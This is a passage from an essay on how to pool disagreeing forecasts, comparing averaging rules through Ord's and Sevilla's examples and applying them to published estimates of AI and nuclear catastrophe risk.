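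Someone who accepts this argument would use the superforecasters' medians as published, which rank nuclear weapons first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction. But the median is unstable when a panel splits into two camps, as the follow-up project's 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants did. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If everyone had given their group's median, the pooled median would have been about 10%. One more sceptic would have moved it to 0.12%, and one more concerned participant would have moved it to 20%.

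### Ord's gamble

Ord's main objection to the geometric mean of odds is about decisions. You can have something worth 10 for certain, or you can take a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. One expert puts p at 10% and the other puts it at 0.1%. Ord then makes the second expert far more confident, and finally makes the prize a thousand times bigger:

| Second expert's estimate | Prize | Expected value, arithmetic mean | Expected value, geometric mean of odds |
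|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 25.25 | 5.2 |
| 0.0000001% | 500 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.0000001% | 500,000 | 25,000 | 5.3 |

The gamble beats the sure 10 in every row under the arithmetic mean and in none under the geometric mean of odds. Ord thinks refusing the gamble in the last row is crazy, because if one of two experts gives a 10% chance of winning 500,000, you should take the gamble however low the other expert's estimate is. Spending money to prevent catastrophes is a similar choice, since the expected number of lives saved is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe.

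Sevilla replied that the example quietly assumes that only one of the experts is right. If the second expert has strong evidence and has already taken the first expert's opinion into account, turning down the gamble may be correct. He also argued that the best pooled probability can't depend on what we want to use it for. Ideally, it is the probability of the event E given that the forecasters said what they said:

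P(E | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(E) × P(p₁, …, pₙ | E)

The last factor requires a model of how people arrive at their numbers and how much information they share. We rarely have one, so every pooling rule is an approximation.

Sevilla seems right about this, because expected value is proportional to whichever probability we choose, and that doesn't tell us how to choose one. The gamble is attractive because the expert who said 10% might be right, which is the one-model argument again, and that possibility is hard to dismiss for AI.

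### When survival time matters

Ord also described a case where the arithmetic mean does badly. One expert puts the annual chance that an institution fails at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and we want to know how long the institution will last. With a constant annual risk p, the expected lifespan is 1/p years. The arithmetic mean of the risks is 5.05%, which gives about 20 years. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of 1.04%, or about 96 years. Ord prefers to average the two experts' expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years. This corresponds to an annual risk of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two probabilities.

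Sevilla objected that working out each expert's expected lifespan before pooling throws away information. Another reader then pointed out, and Sevilla agreed, that turning a pooled annual risk into a lifespan has the same flaw as converting it into a risk per century, because both ignore what we learn from each year of survival. If one of the two experts is right, 5.05% is the correct risk for the first year and 505 years is the correct expected lifespan.

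The same difference can reverse a ranking. The earlier pair put the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and 2%, and agree on 0.2% for nuclear war. If each is equally likely to be right about AI, the chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 1.005%, about five times the chance of nuclear war. But the expected time until an AI catastrophe is 5,025 years (the average of 10,000 and 50), compared with 500 years for nuclear war, so nuclear war ranks first by that measure.

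### Three cards

Ord's last example involves no disagreement. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to Alice, Bob and Carol. The highest card wins, and you want to know the chance that Carol will win. Alice looks at her card and says 50%, so she can't have the king. Bob also says 50%, so he can't have it either. Carol must have it, so the right answer is 100%.

Every average of 50% and 50% is 50%. Extremizing doesn't help, because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. Even someone who starts from the correct prior of one in three and treats the two forecasts as independent evidence only gets to 67%. But if Alice and Bob were forecasting the toss of a fair coin, 50% would be right. Since the right answer can differ when the forecasts are the same, no formula that uses only the forecasts can always be right.

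Sevilla considered the card game unusual, and noted that the example stops working if you also ask Carol. The game also violates Neyman and Roughgarden's condition that each extra expert adds less than the one before. But forecasts of AI risk could have a similar structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if AI systems seek power and our defences fail, and each has an independent 10% chance. One expert learns that AI systems will seek power, and another learns that our defences will fail. Each now puts the risk at 10%, so all three rules give 10%, even though the experts' combined knowledge implies that the catastrophe will happen.

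### Different rules for different risks

If the right rule depends on the kind of disagreement, AI and nuclear risk may need different ones. People who disagree about AI may have incompatible models of the world, which favours the arithmetic mean. Disagreement about nuclear war may be only about quantities within a shared model, such as the annual chance of a war, which favours the geometric mean of odds. Applying these rules to the medians from the first table would give 7.1% for AI and 5.7% for nuclear weapons. Swapping the rules would reverse the ranking, with 5.2% for AI and 6.0% for nuclear weapons.

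There is good evidence that the disagreement about AI is deep. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the 22 participants eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. Yet the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring them closer together. One of the best, on whether independent evaluators will find dangerous abilities such as self-replication, should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

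However, nuclear forecasters disagree about models too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, some participants started from a base rate of zero because no nuclear catastrophe has happened. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about how to count near misses and whether the soot from a nuclear war would cause a severe winter at all.

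The medians for extinction follow a similar pattern. The experts' figure is 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and 7.9 times for AI. The institute did observe less disagreement about nuclear risk overall, but that is a difference of degree. The lack of convergence isn't specific to AI either, since few people in the XPT changed their minds about anything.

The disagreement about AI is also partly about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The arithmetic mean of these is 35.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 34.8%, so the choice of rule hardly matters here.

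Choosing a separate rule for each risk also creates a logical problem. If we use the arithmetic mean for AI because one person's view of the world may be right, we should give that person's view of nuclear war the same chance of being right. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons, so at least some of the disagreement is probably about risk in general. Separate rules also give an analyst more freedom to arrive at a preferred ranking.

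A better use of the distinction is to apply the same two-step procedure to every risk. The first step groups people who share a model into a camp and pools each camp's estimates with the geometric mean of odds. The second takes the arithmetic mean of the camps' results, weighted by the number of people in each. In the earlier panel of five, the AI estimates were 0.01%, 0.1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. If the lowest two form one camp and the other three form another, the camps pool to 0.03% and 13.1%, and the weighted mean is 7.9%. Splitting the nuclear estimates in the same place gives 2.4%, so AI ranks first. Moving the 3% AI estimate into the lower camp raises the AI result to 10.1% and leaves the ranking unchanged, but someone still has to decide which people belong in each camp.

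### Ranking without pooling

Philosophers who write about peer disagreement ask what you should do when someone as careful and well informed as you reaches a different answer. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly objects that whoever weighed the evidence correctly has less reason to change their mind. Adam Elga defends giving a peer's view the same weight as your own, but adds that in disputes like the one over abortion, people disagree about so many connected questions that they may not regard each other as peers. The disagreement between the two camps on AI looks more like the abortion dispute than the one over the bill.

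Even people who agree to split the difference still have to choose between the midpoint in probabilities and the midpoint in log odds.

The alternative is not to pool at all. Philosophers who accept imprecise probabilities think that a reasonable opinion can be a set of probabilities. In Isaac Levi's version, an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one member of the set. For a ranking, the natural counterpart is to put one risk above another only if every view in the set does. Treating each XPT group's pair of medians as one view gives:

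| | Superforecasters: AI, nuclear | Domain experts: AI, nuclear | Higher in both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001%, 0.001% | 0.02%, 0.02% | Neither |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03%, 0.01% | 1.1%, 0.12% | AI |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38%, 0.074% | 3%, 0.55% | AI |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13%, 4% | 12%, 8% | Neither |

We need to report each group's estimates for AI and nuclear weapons together. If we only report that extinction risk by 2100 is between 0.38% and 3% for AI and between 0.074% and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, the ranges overlap and readers can't tell that both groups put AI first.

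Individual forecasters would rarely all agree on a ranking, because a single eccentric answer breaks unanimity. Anyone with the XPT data could instead count how many participants put AI above nuclear weapons, which doesn't require a pooling rule. Sevilla suggests publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles along with the number of forecasts. If one risk is higher at every percentile, all three rules give the same ranking.

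Elga has a well-known objection to imprecise probabilities. Bet A loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But someone who puts the event's probability at "between 10% and 80%" could turn down each bet in turn, because each loses money on average for some probabilities in that range. A person with a single probability would always want at least one of them.

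A funder who can't rank AI against nuclear weapons still has to spend the money, and could support work on both risks or pay for research that might settle the disagreement. Sevilla thinks the spread of forecasts is mainly useful for judging the value of such research, because a wide spread suggests that new information could change the estimate a lot. Some decisions don't need a pooled number. One sceptic in the follow-up project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.
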